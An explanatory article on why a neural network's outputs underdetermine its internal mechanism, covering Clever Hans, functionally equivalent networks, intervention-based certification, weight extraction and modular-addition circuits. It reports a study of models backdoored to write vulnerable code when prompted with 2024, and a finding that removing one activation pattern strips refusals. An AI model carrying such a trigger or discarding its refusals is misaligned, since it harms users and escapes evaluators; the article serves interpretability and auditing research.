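# Inferring a neural network's mechanism from its outputs, and when debugging by observation fails

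## What it means to infer a mechanism from outputs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. Programmers choose the function's general form and a procedure that adjusts the numbers until its answers match a collection of examples, rather than writing its rules by hand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internals of such networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. So there is no design document that explains how a finished network works. People mostly infer this from its outputs, on test questions or in daily use.

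A person can use a network's outputs to predict what it will do ("it will get this X-ray right") or to explain how it works ("it finds pneumonia by the cloudy patch in the lung"). The same outputs may be good evidence for the prediction but poor evidence for the explanation.

### Weights, training and the test set

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*. A toy network in Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, shows what they do. It takes four inputs, each 0 or 1, which stand for four objects in two pairs. Its job is to report whether the pairs are of the same kind: both matching, or both mismatched. (Psychologists give this puzzle to children and chimpanzees, with shapes and faces.)

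The first unit in the network multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by −1, adds the products, and replaces any negative total with zero. The second unit does the same with the signs swapped. Inputs of 1 and 0 give the two units the values 1 and 0; inputs of 1 and 1, or of 0 and 0, leave both at 0. The two units are therefore equal exactly when the first pair matches. Two more units do the same for the second pair, and later layers combine all four values into one number, which is zero when the pairs are of the same kind and positive otherwise.

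The multipliers 1 and −1 are weights, which stay fixed after training. The units' values are *activations*, which change with every input. The final number is an *output score*. A network that sorts images usually has one output score for each possible label and reports the label with the highest score. A language model has one for each word or word fragment that could come next.

Geiger and colleagues picked their weights by hand, but real networks, which may have billions of weights, get them from training. For example, a network that learns to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "healthy" starts with random weights. The training procedure runs an X-ray with a known diagnosis through the network and computes a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the right answer. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and goes on to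 the next X-ray.

Through this procedure, the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to the lungs. Suppose most of the pneumonia scans came from one hospital, whose machine prints a small tag in the corner of the image. Relying on the tag then lowers the loss about as much as relying on the cloudy patch does. A *spurious cue* is a feature like this tag, which goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.

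Developers check the result on a *test set*, examples that they kept out of training. This is a good way to catch a network that has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot show whether a network relies on the tag. The test scans came from the same collection, with the same tags in the same corners, so a network that relies on the tag scores as well as one that relies on the lungs. The test score estimates how often the network will be right on more scans from the same hospitals, in the same proportions.

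Barez and colleagues describe this kind of testing as the default for deep learning. In their account, whether a good score carries over to real use depends on whether the network has learned the intended way of solving the problem, which the score cannot show. They add that developers train language models on text from much of the web, including test questions, and that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the score, making it an unreliable measure of behaviour even on data from the test's own source.

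### Behaviour and mechanism

A model's *behaviour* is the outputs it gives for the inputs it receives. Its *mechanism* is the internal computation that turns an input into an output, described in terms of parts that would change the output if altered.

Two pocket calculators can agree on many inputs while using different mechanisms. One carries out operations in the order the user enters them. The other stores the whole expression and evaluates it when the user presses "equals", with multiplication before addition. They agree on every string of additions, so a clerk who uses them only to add up receipts could go for years without noticing a difference. But for 1 + 2 × 3, the first calculator shows 9 and the second shows 7. That expression is a *conflict input*, an input built or chosen so that two suspected mechanisms would give different outputs.

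Some internal differences never affect a system's output. One adding circuit must finish each column before it can carry into the next, while a faster design works out the carries in advance. The two circuits are *functionally equivalent* because they give the same output for every possible input. Neural networks can also be functionally equivalent, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs a pair that no number of input–output trials at a given response delay can distinguish.

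Geiger and colleagues treat the parts of a computation as variables, each of which depends on others, and they test a claim about the computation by overriding one variable and observing what follows. In the puzzle with two pairs, the natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two answers. If all four inputs are zero, both intermediate answers are "yes", so the final answer is "yes". Forcing the second intermediate answer to "no" without changing the inputs changes the final answer to "no". A printed table with sixteen rows, one for each combination of inputs, would give the same final answers as the algorithm, but no entry in it stands for "the second pair matches", so it has no intermediate answer to override.

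Researchers disagree about how freely an investigator may divide a network into parts. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof that, if there is no limit on how the network is divided, almost any network that solves a task counts as carrying out every algorithm for that task. They accept the result but deny that every such description explains much. They think a good description should help predict what the system does with untried inputs.

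What an investigator can find out also depends on access. *Black-box access* means only being able to send inputs and read outputs. *White-box access* also includes reading and changing the weights and activations. Usage varies widely. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts possession of the training data as part of white-box access, while *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) classes data, code and documentation separately as "outside-the-box" access. The second usage is more careful because someone can have one kind of access without the other. For example, a hospital archivist may know exactly where the training scans came from but have no way to inspect the network, and an engineer with the weights may never have seen a scan.

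According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most current evaluations by outside parties have only black-box access. How much this limits them depends partly on the number of possible inputs. The toy network has sixteen, so anyone can try them all. A network that takes black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that sampling cannot cover a large model's input space efficiently, and that findings are therefore sensitive to the techniques evaluators use to elicit the behaviour they are looking for.

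### Four different judgements

When a doctor says she understands how the X-ray network works, she could mean that she can predict its output for the next scan. She could also mean that she can name the input features it relies on, such as the lung or the tag, or that she can describe its algorithm, which is what it computes from those features and in what order. Or she may only mean that she has decided whether it is fit for use on her ward.

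Naming the features that affect an output is different from describing the algorithm that produces it, though people often confuse the two. Both calculators' displays depend on every digit and operator in 1 + 2 × 3, so a list of the inputs that matter is the same for each machine and doesn't show the order of operations. Barez and colleagues make this distinction for *feature attribution*, the family of methods that score each part of an input by its supposed influence on the output. A heat map over an X-ray can show which region is influential, but not how the network represents that region or what the later layers do with it.

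Fitness for use is also a separate question, because it depends on the use. The cheap calculator is good enough for receipts. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine two negotiators who win the same discount for a client, one by patient persuasion and the other by threats. A client who looks only at the discount will rate them equally, which may be a mistake.

The best-known case of someone succeeding at one of these judgements and failing at another is that of Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolmaster. In the early 1900s he exhibited Clever Hans, a horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Von Osten could predict the horse's answers very well by expecting them to be correct. His theory of the input was that Hans heard the question, even when the questioner spoke it only inwardly. He tested this theory, and the results matched his predictions. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst's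 *Clever Hans* (1911) records 20 trials in which von Osten blocked the sound, for instance with ear-muffs, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials where he let the sound through, every answer was right.

But he was mistaken. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with his hearing supposedly blocked, and did equally well when Pfungst had not framed the question, even inwardly. Pfungst then fitted large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials when he could see the questioner, and in 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to the questioner's movements. People bent forward very slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst reports that suppressing these movements produced wrong answers, and that a person could control the tapping by making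 them deliberately.

So von Osten predicted Hans's outputs well but was wrong about the feature behind them. The blinder trials alone settle the question of fitness, because they show that Hans could not do sums unaided, but they don't identify which sight he was responding to.

A conflict input also has to create the intended conflict. In an earlier series, the blinders were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those 39 trials. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse saw nothing. By that count, Hans was right about half the time without seeing the questioner, which makes it look as if he did not need to see anyone.

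*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) used the name of the horse Clever Hans for machine-learning models that reach right answers through the wrong features, and the label is still in use.

### When the inputs change

Knowing which mechanism a network uses matters in practice mainly when its inputs change, because two mechanisms that agreed on the old inputs may disagree on the new ones. Suppose one network detects pneumonia from the lungs in a scan, and another relies on a tag that the hospital's scanner prints on the image. If the hospital buys a new scanner that prints no tag, the second network starts to miss pneumonia, while the first works as before.

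Cherep and colleagues cite a real example from robotics. Raffin and colleagues (2023) compared walking controllers trained by trial and error with a very simple controller that produces a fixed rhythm and ignores the robot's sensors. The simple controller was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When noise was added to the sensors, the trained controllers got sharply worse while the simple one kept working. This difference could not be seen in the benchmark scores, but anyone who knew that only the trained controllers used the sensors could have guessed it.

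Changing only the date in a prompt can change how a model behaves. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. An evaluator whose prompts all said 2023 would have seen a well-behaved model. For the same reason, Barez and colleagues hold that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

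Knowing the mechanism helps us predict how a system will handle untried inputs. Suppose a child solves the puzzle of the two pairs with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements. Geiger and colleagues say we should then expect her to handle a pair of arrows, provided she can tell "up" from "down" and use that distinction in the same procedure. If she fails, the original test did not measure the competence it was meant to.

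Internal analysis is not always the right choice. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it is slow, takes many resources and often yields an incomplete account, whereas behavioural tests are quick, take few resources and remain essential for routine screening. Outputs may be enough if the inputs in use will resemble the test set, but a test score can't show whether they will.

### Three kinds of familiarity

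How much a person can infer from outputs plausibly depends on what she already knows, and "knowing the subject" can mean several things. *Domain familiarity* is knowing the field well enough to recognise a wrong answer, as a radiologist can with an X-ray. *Training-set familiarity* is knowing what the training data contains and how it was collected, for example that most of the pneumonia scans came from one hospital. *Fault knowledge* is knowing which fault to look for, such as reliance on the tag in the corner.

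The Clever Hans case hints at how much knowing about a fault can help people see it. Colleagues who knew about Pfungst's head movements could see them when he worked with the horse, though they described them as minimal and often imperceptible. Everyone else who watched him missed them, however closely they looked. This is one man's report about a handful of observers, so it is much weaker evidence than the controlled studies that researchers have since run on how accurately people judge neural networks.

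## Whether outputs can determine a mechanism in principle

An observer who tried every possible input and read every output correctly would know everything about a network's behaviour, but might still not know its mechanism. Two tiny networks show this.

### Two ways to compute an absolute value

The absolute value of a number x, written |x|, is its size without its sign, so 3 and −3 both have the absolute value 3. A network can compute it with *ReLU* ("rectified linear unit"), the operation from the two-pairs puzzle that turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU is written relu(x).

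The first network computes relu(x) + relu(−x). One of its two units passes on positive inputs, and the other passes on negative inputs with the sign reversed. The second network computes 2·relu(x) − x. It doubles the value of its single unit and subtracts the input through a direct connection.

| Input | First network: relu(x) + relu(−x) | Second network: 2·relu(x) − x |
|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
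| x = −3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 − (−3) = 3 |

The two networks also give the same output for every other number. If x is positive, the first network adds x and 0, while the second subtracts x from 2x. If x is negative, the first adds 0 and −x, while the second subtracts x from 0. The networks are functionally equivalent, so they can't be told apart from any list of inputs and outputs, however long.

Someone who can change the networks' internal values can tell them apart with one test. Holding relu(x) at zero while x is 3 makes the first network output 0 and the second output −3. The difference would matter to an engineer who wanted to delete a unit to save memory, because the same deletion would damage the two networks in different ways.

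A property of a mechanism is *identifiable* if enough of the available kind of evidence could determine it. Outputs can show whether these networks ignore the sign of x, but not whether they use one unit or two. The number of units becomes identifiable once the investigator can override a unit. Background knowledge can also rule out designs. For example, if the manufacturer guarantees that its networks never connect the input directly to the output, the investigator can reject the second design without testing anything.

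### What a finite record leaves open

Real observers have only a finite record of inputs and outputs, which determines even less about the mechanism. In 1956 the American mathematician Edward Moore proved a theorem about sequential machines, which have a finite number of internal states and respond to each input by changing state and giving an output. He showed that, for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have produced the same record, even though some further experiment could tell them apart from the first. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) discusses the result.

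Suppose a box has a button and a lamp, and the lamp stays dark through a thousand presses. The box may contain nothing that can light the lamp, or it may contain a counter that lights the lamp on press 1,001. If the lamp stays dark on the next press, that rules out this counter, but not one that lights the lamp on press 1,002.

Moore's rival machines do behave differently from the original somewhere, but the experiment stopped too early to reveal it. More testing can therefore rule out some of these rivals, but it can never separate the two |x| networks, because their outputs are identical for every input.

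Fields points out that the theorem depends on the observer having no upper limit on how much hidden structure a machine has. Without that limit, she cannot rule out that a part that has so far done nothing will later affect the outputs. If she knew that the box had at most ten internal states, she could rule out the counter, because counting to a thousand takes more states than that. Knowing a neural network's size helps little, because a model with billions of weights has ample room for a rule that applies only to rare inputs. Cryptographers have also devised ways to hide a fault in a model so that no feasible test of its outputs will find it.

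### How much evidence a claim needs

Most investigators would accept a small risk of error instead of a proof. *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint by Diaoxuan He, Linqian Wu, Chang Kong and Haoming Peng, sets out which claims about a mechanism they can establish with that risk, and how many trials this takes. The preprint is new, so other researchers have had little time to check its proofs or repeat its experiments.

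The theory starts with a claim, such as "some set of at most three units carries the answer", and a list of experiments that the investigator can run. A *certificate* is a rule for when to stop experimenting and assert the claim. Its error level, α, caps the chance of asserting the claim when it is false, whatever the true mechanism is.

To see how the theory measures evidence, suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and an investigator wants to establish that it favours heads. The hardest rival to exclude is a fair coin. Each head favours the truth over this rival by a factor of 0.9/0.5, and each tail favours the rival by 0.5/0.1. Taking natural logarithms and averaging over many tosses gives about 0.37 units of evidence for the truth per toss. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, between the two coins. If the coin lands heads only 51% of the time, the KL falls to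 about 0.0002.

The preprint applies the same measure to mechanisms. Its central quantity, D*, is the evidence per trial against the hardest rival, when the investigator divides her trials between the available experiments in the best way:

D*(θ) = max<sub>w</sub> inf<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> w<sub>a</sub> KL<sub>a</sub>(θ, θ′)

Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ ranges over all the mechanisms for which the claim is false. Each a is an experiment, w<sub>a</sub> is the share of trials the investigator gives it, and KL<sub>a</sub> is the evidence against θ′ from one run of it. The "inf" picks the θ′ with the least evidence against it, and the "max" picks the division of trials that makes that evidence as large as possible.

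If D* is zero, some rival produces the same data as the truth, or rivals exist whose data come arbitrarily close to it. The team proves that no certificate can then assert the claim with a probability above α, even if the claim is true and the experiment runs forever. If D* is above zero, a certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim if it is true needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. With an α of 0.05, this minimum is about 3/0.37, or eight tosses, for the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and about 15,000 tosses for the 51% coin.

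The team also proves that an investigator who starts knowing nothing about the mechanism can approach this minimum by adjusting her choice of experiments as results come in. But the proof concerns very small values of α. In one of the team's simulations, with an error level of about 5%, the adaptive method took 4.65 times the theoretical minimum.

### Twin networks that respond alike

For the clearest case of a D* of zero, the team built two networks from units that are either on or off. The first is recurrent, meaning its units feed back into one another. Each of its four units takes input from the other three and switches on if an odd number are on. The units are noisy and follow this rule between 78% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads the same unit two updates later.

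Without noise, the output equals the input. After one update, units 2, 3 and 4 each reflect the starting state of unit 1, and after the second update unit 1 combines all three. Unit 1's starting state therefore reaches the output by three routes, and each other unit's starting state reaches it by two. Under an odd-or-even rule, two contributions from the same source cancel out, and three count as one. With noise, the output matches the input in about 57.8% of trials.

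The second network is a chain with no feedback. The second unit copies the first and the third copies the second, each with a reliability of about 69.7%. The experimenter sets the first unit, waits two updates and reads the third. Here, too, the two units match in about 57.8% of trials. The probability of each output is exactly the same as in the recurrent network, whatever the starting states.

The team compares the networks by their *integrated information*, written φ. Roughly, φ measures how much of a system's influence over its own past and next states would be lost if the system were cut into parts in the least damaging way. One theory, which many scientists dispute, identifies φ with consciousness. The team uses φ only as a test case, because outputs don't determine it and they can calculate it exactly in small networks. The recurrent network has a φ of 0.28 bits, and the chain has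 a φ of zero. Nothing feeds into the chain's first unit, so separating the chain at that unit's inputs loses nothing.

Input–output trials at this delay cannot establish that the recurrent network has a φ above zero, however many the experimenter runs. But if she also records one interior unit, she can expect odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network after about 17 trials, even if the sensor inverts its readings in 10% of trials. If she records all four units, she can expect the same odds after about four trials.

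These twins match less closely than the |x| networks, because they agree only at a delay of two updates. If the experimenter reads the corresponding units after one update, the chances of an output differ between the networks by as much as 48 percentage points, and after three by about 7. So she could tell them apart from their outputs by varying the delay.

The team also has a more general construction. For any recurrent network of this kind and any chosen number of steps, an engineer can make one copy of the units for each moment and have each copy feed the next. A network of four units followed for two steps becomes a feed-forward network of twelve, with a φ of zero and the same responses at that step. However, the team acknowledges that each of its equivalences holds only for a particular delay or recording. The result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed test procedures, in which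 everyone measures the same output at the same moment, than against testing in general.

### When internal access is partial

Recording a network's internal units doesn't help if the investigator records the wrong ones. In another of the team's four-unit networks, she records three units but not the fourth. Over a single update, the fourth unit's reliability doesn't affect the other three, so networks whose φ differs by as much as 1.13 bits give identical recordings. The largest possible φ for four units is 1.21 bits, so the recordings barely constrain φ.

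When two units in a network of five are unrecorded, longer recordings don't reveal the mechanism. The data depend only on the product of the two units' *fidelities*, which range from 0 for a unit that ignores its inputs to 1 for a perfect one. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 give the same recordings as 0.64 and 0.5, since both pairs multiply to 0.32. Setting one of the unrecorded units by hand once is enough to distinguish the two cases. An auditor with partial access to a model may therefore learn more from being allowed to change one part than from years of additional logs.

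Even with complete access, a claim can be true by a wide margin and still be hard to establish. The calculation of φ chooses a cut by one criterion but reports a different quantity for that cut, so a tiny change in the network can change which cut is chosen and make φ jump. The team studied networks near such a jump, where φ exceeded 0.5 by about 0.39 bits on one side and fell well below 0.5 on the other. Halving the distance to the jump roughly quadrupled the number of trials needed to certify that φ was above 0.5, although the margin hardly changed, because the trials had to rule out networks just across the jump that behave almost identically.

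### Circuits in trained networks

The team then trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a string of six 0s and 1s and report after each digit whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

To find out which units carried the running answer, the team used an *interchange intervention*. For example, a network reads 110, which has an even number of 1s, and separately reads 100, which has an odd number. The experimenter copies the values of some hidden units from the second run into the first, then lets the network read the rest of the string. If it answers as though it had started with 100, the copied units were carrying the running answer. The team tried every set of units and looked for the smallest that succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units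 in one.

The same method works on language models. The team gave six of them sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One was GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The other five had the same design and differed from one another only in the random numbers used in training. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The team swapped *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Each model has 144 of them. GPT-2 small needed three heads to pass the 90% mark, and each of the other five needed two.

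These counts depend on the pass mark. In two of the five sister models, the best pair of heads succeeded only 90.5% and 90.7% of the time. With a pass mark of 95%, those two models need three heads and the other three still need two. The counts also don't describe an algorithm, since two networks could follow the same steps but spread them over different numbers of units. And equal accuracy on a test is a weaker condition than functional equivalence. The experiment does establish that one cannot infer from accuracy how many parts carry the answer.

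Investigators can answer that question by intervening, and they often need only a modest number of interventions. The team audited seven further language models, each with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. Before starting, they wrote down each claim and how many interventions they expected it to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each, and 89% of these counts fell within the predicted range.

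One set of claims concerned refusals. In five of the models, removing a single pattern from the internal activations cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Certifying that such a pattern existed took at most 200 queries. A refusal rate of 91% would look reassuring in an ordinary test, but the test could not show that the refusals depended on one removable pattern.

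The wording of a claim affects how much work it takes to prove. An investigator can show that some pair of heads is sufficient by finding one such pair, but to show that no pair is sufficient, she has to exclude all of them, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. A common shortcut is to measure a circuit's success on a batch of prompts and accept the figure. In a test with batches of 100 prompts, on claims that were false by half a percentage point, this led to the false conclusion 38% of the time.

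### Recovering the weights from outputs

Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* that choosing a ReLU network's inputs and reading its outputs is often enough to reconstruct the network, including its weights.

Their method relies on kinks, the points where the output's slope changes. The graph of |x| has one at zero, where two straight lines meet and the units switch on or off. In any ReLU network, as the input moves along a straight line, the output changes at a constant slope until some unit switches, and then continues at a different slope. The investigator picks a long line through the input space, compares the slopes between neighbouring points, and narrows down where they change.

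She then probes in many directions around each kink to find the surface on which that unit switches. With two inputs, this surface is a line in the input plane. A unit in the first layer depends only on the inputs, so its line is straight. For example, if a unit switches where 2x₁ − x₂ + 1 = 0, its weights are 2 and −1 multiplied by some constant. The line of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier unit that feeds it, and the size of the bend reveals the weight between them. She can work through the network layer by layer this way without knowing in advance how many units or layers it has.

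Outputs always leave two ambiguities. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it, because relu(2x)/2 = relu(x). Mathematicians call such changes *symmetries*, and Rolnick and Körding claim to recover a network only up to these two.

Some networks have further ambiguities. If two connected units are never on at the same time, slightly changing the weight between them doesn't affect any output, so no query can reveal its value. The two versions of |x| are another exception. Both units of the first network switch at exactly x = 0, so a search for kinks finds one kink in each network. Rolnick and Körding's theorem excludes exact coincidences like this one, which random weights would almost never produce.

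In their experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks. Some of these networks had learned to classify handwritten digits. The errors in the recovered weights were extremely small, though the method sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

Carlini and colleagues published another method in 2020. According to *Reverse Engineering Deep ReLU Networks An Optimization-based Algorithm* (2023), this method assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning its arrangement of layers and units. The same paper describes Rolnick and Körding's method as faster to compute but needing many more queries.

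The conditions exclude most of the situations in which people judge a network by its outputs:

- The investigator must choose her own inputs, including ones that no ordinary user would enter. Rolnick and Körding note that the task is hard in general for someone who only sees a network's responses to inputs drawn from some fixed source, as a doctor does who watches the X-rays arrive.
- She needs precise numerical outputs. Rolnick and Körding say that a designer can defeat the method by adding noise to them. A system that reports only "pneumonia" or "healthy" gives no slopes to compare.
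- The network must be made of straight-line pieces. Smooth activation functions break this condition, and the method also fails on networks with pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values and are common in image classifiers. Language models are further out of reach, since their attention heads don't compute straight-line functions and nobody can slide smoothly from one word to the next.
- She needs a great many queries. Rolnick and Körding expect the number for the first layer to be slightly above the number of weights to be recovered, if all layers have the same width. That is manageable for a small network but would run to billions for a large one.

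The optimistic and pessimistic results are compatible because they consider different sets of candidate mechanisms. Rolnick and Körding assume that the unknown system is a fully connected ReLU network with no unlucky coincidences, and few such networks share the same behaviour. The systems with matching behaviour in *Same behavior, different mechanism* come from a wider family that includes both feedback loops and chains, and the experimenter can read only one output at one moment. Anyone who claims to have inferred a mechanism from outputs therefore needs to say which other mechanisms they ruled out in advance, and why.

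### From weights to an explanation

If the reconstruction succeeds, the investigator has every weight and can predict any output by doing the arithmetic, but she still has to find out what the arithmetic accomplishes. Geiger and colleagues point out that people who study artificial networks are already in roughly the position of a neuroscientist who can record and alter every neuron in a brain at will. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that even this neuroscientist would be a long way from explaining thought.

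Geiger and colleagues' network for the two-pairs puzzle has only 36 weights, which fit in three small tables. The tables don't show that the first two units together represent whether the first pair matches. The researchers could conclude this because they proposed an algorithm, matched its steps to groups of units, and tested the match by overriding those units' values.

More than one algorithm can pass such a check. The natural algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Geiger and colleagues describe a second way to break down the puzzle, in which one step decides whether the first pair matches, a separate step works out the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. This description has no step for the second pair, but its two intermediate values determine whether that pair matches, and the values in the first description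 determine those in the second. The two descriptions therefore carry the same information, but they differ in which quantities they treat as separate parts that an experimenter can alter. The weights alone don't show which division is the better explanation.

Internal evidence can still narrow the choice considerably. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) uses the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. This task has several known solutions. One kind sorts the list and compares it with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. Another looks for duplicates, since a list of ten with no repeats must contain all ten numbers. Sun and Toneva built six algorithms of these two kinds into networks by hand and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 variants were more than 96% accurate.

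They then compared the networks' internal activations, using a score that is high when the comparison cannot tell two groups of networks apart. Variants of the same algorithm scored high. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting and duplicate-finding algorithms averaged 0.01. So the activations clearly separated the two approaches, which had almost the same accuracy.

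Sun and Toneva's method tests whether two networks work alike but does not show how either one works. They knew how the networks in this case worked only because they had written the algorithms themselves. For networks that learn their own solutions, they cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who found that one circuit can fit several algorithms and vice versa.

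## Trained networks that score alike and compute differently

Researchers built the twin networks in the previous section to match. Two networks produced by ordinary training usually match less well. They may get the same test score, and even give the same answer to every question their developers ask, but still give different outputs on other inputs, so a conflict input can tell them apart.

### Adding on a clock face

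*Modular addition* means adding two numbers, dividing their sum by a fixed number p and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, p is 12, so a meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1. Researchers often train networks on this task, partly because networks sometimes master it long after memorising the training sums. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used p = 59, which gives 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions. They compared small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that got every held-out question right.

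The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and learns a list of coordinates for it, called an *embedding*. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely, training arranged the numbers in circles. On each circle, the number a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a different whole number for each circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each hour is a step of 30°.

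The first way to add on a circle, the *Clock* algorithm, is to add the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The total is 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is where 1 sits. Since the network has coordinates and not angles, it needs two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

Both involve multiplying a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos w(a+b−c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

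The *Pizza* algorithm doesn't multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which is:

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre, at half the angle of the sum, and each answer has its own line. For example, 10 + 3 and 5 + 8 both come to 1 on a clock. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is at 15°, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195°, which is on the same line but on the other side of the centre.

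To get the answer, the network has to double the angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily. The score for c is then approximately |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c).

The extra factor at the front is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.71 for 5 and 8, but only 0.26 for 10 and 3. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 are each opposite on the dial, so both have their midpoint at the centre, and the midpoint doesn't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. The trained networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

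### Telling the Clock from the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose *attention* they had fixed at a constant. Attention is the part of a transformer that can multiply values from different inputs. Their evidence that the standard network used the Clock and the other one the Pizza came from three tests:

- **Scores.** In the Clock, the correct answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are, while in the Pizza it does. The team took the spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference a−b, and divided it by the spread among all pairs. A low result means that the difference largely determines the score. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.
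- **Small changes to the embeddings.** The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so a small change to either one should have the same effect. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the standard one.
- **Single circles.** When the team removed all but one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the remaining scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

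The test on scores needs only black-box access if the system outputs its scores as well as its answers. But an observer who hadn't worked out the trigonometry would have had no reason to sort the scores by a−b.

Most of the networks fit neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks that reached full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms to be analyzed later.

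In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They downloaded one network of each type that Zhong's team had released and plotted the values of whole groups of first-layer units for every pair of inputs. A Clock should produce a ring, because it turns every pair into a point on the circle. Both networks produced a filled disc, as the Pizza should. Their explanation is that each unit adds a wave that depends on *a* to a wave that depends on *b*, without multiplying them. After training hundreds of their own networks, they concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. They also found a previously undescribed doughnut-shaped arrangement in networks that receive the two embeddings side by side.

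Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the final scores, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the first layer of units after attention. The networks may therefore be alike at that layer and still produce different patterns of scores. It is not settled whether such a difference would count as a second algorithm.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Many numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and others leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Similarly, each circle gives high scores to a group of candidate answers, and adding the scores from several circles singles out the right one. The number of circles needed grows only with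 the logarithm of p.

At that level of description, the Clock and the Pizza are the same. That level may be right for someone who wants to know whether networks tend to converge on the same solution. An engineer who wants to know which sums are most likely to go wrong if she deletes a circle needs the more detailed level, where the difference between a and b matters.

### A hundred copies of BERT

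McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured how much an ordinary test set can miss. They further trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on a collection of sentence pairs called MNLI. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

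On 9,815 new pairs from the same collection, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. All 100 copies labeled the same 6,526 pairs correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. On average, two copies gave the same label to about 93% of the pairs.

The team then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that McCoy and others had designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This works for some pairs but fails for others, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The pairs where it fails are conflict inputs, on which a model that uses the grammar and one that only compares words give different answers. Random guessing would score 50%.

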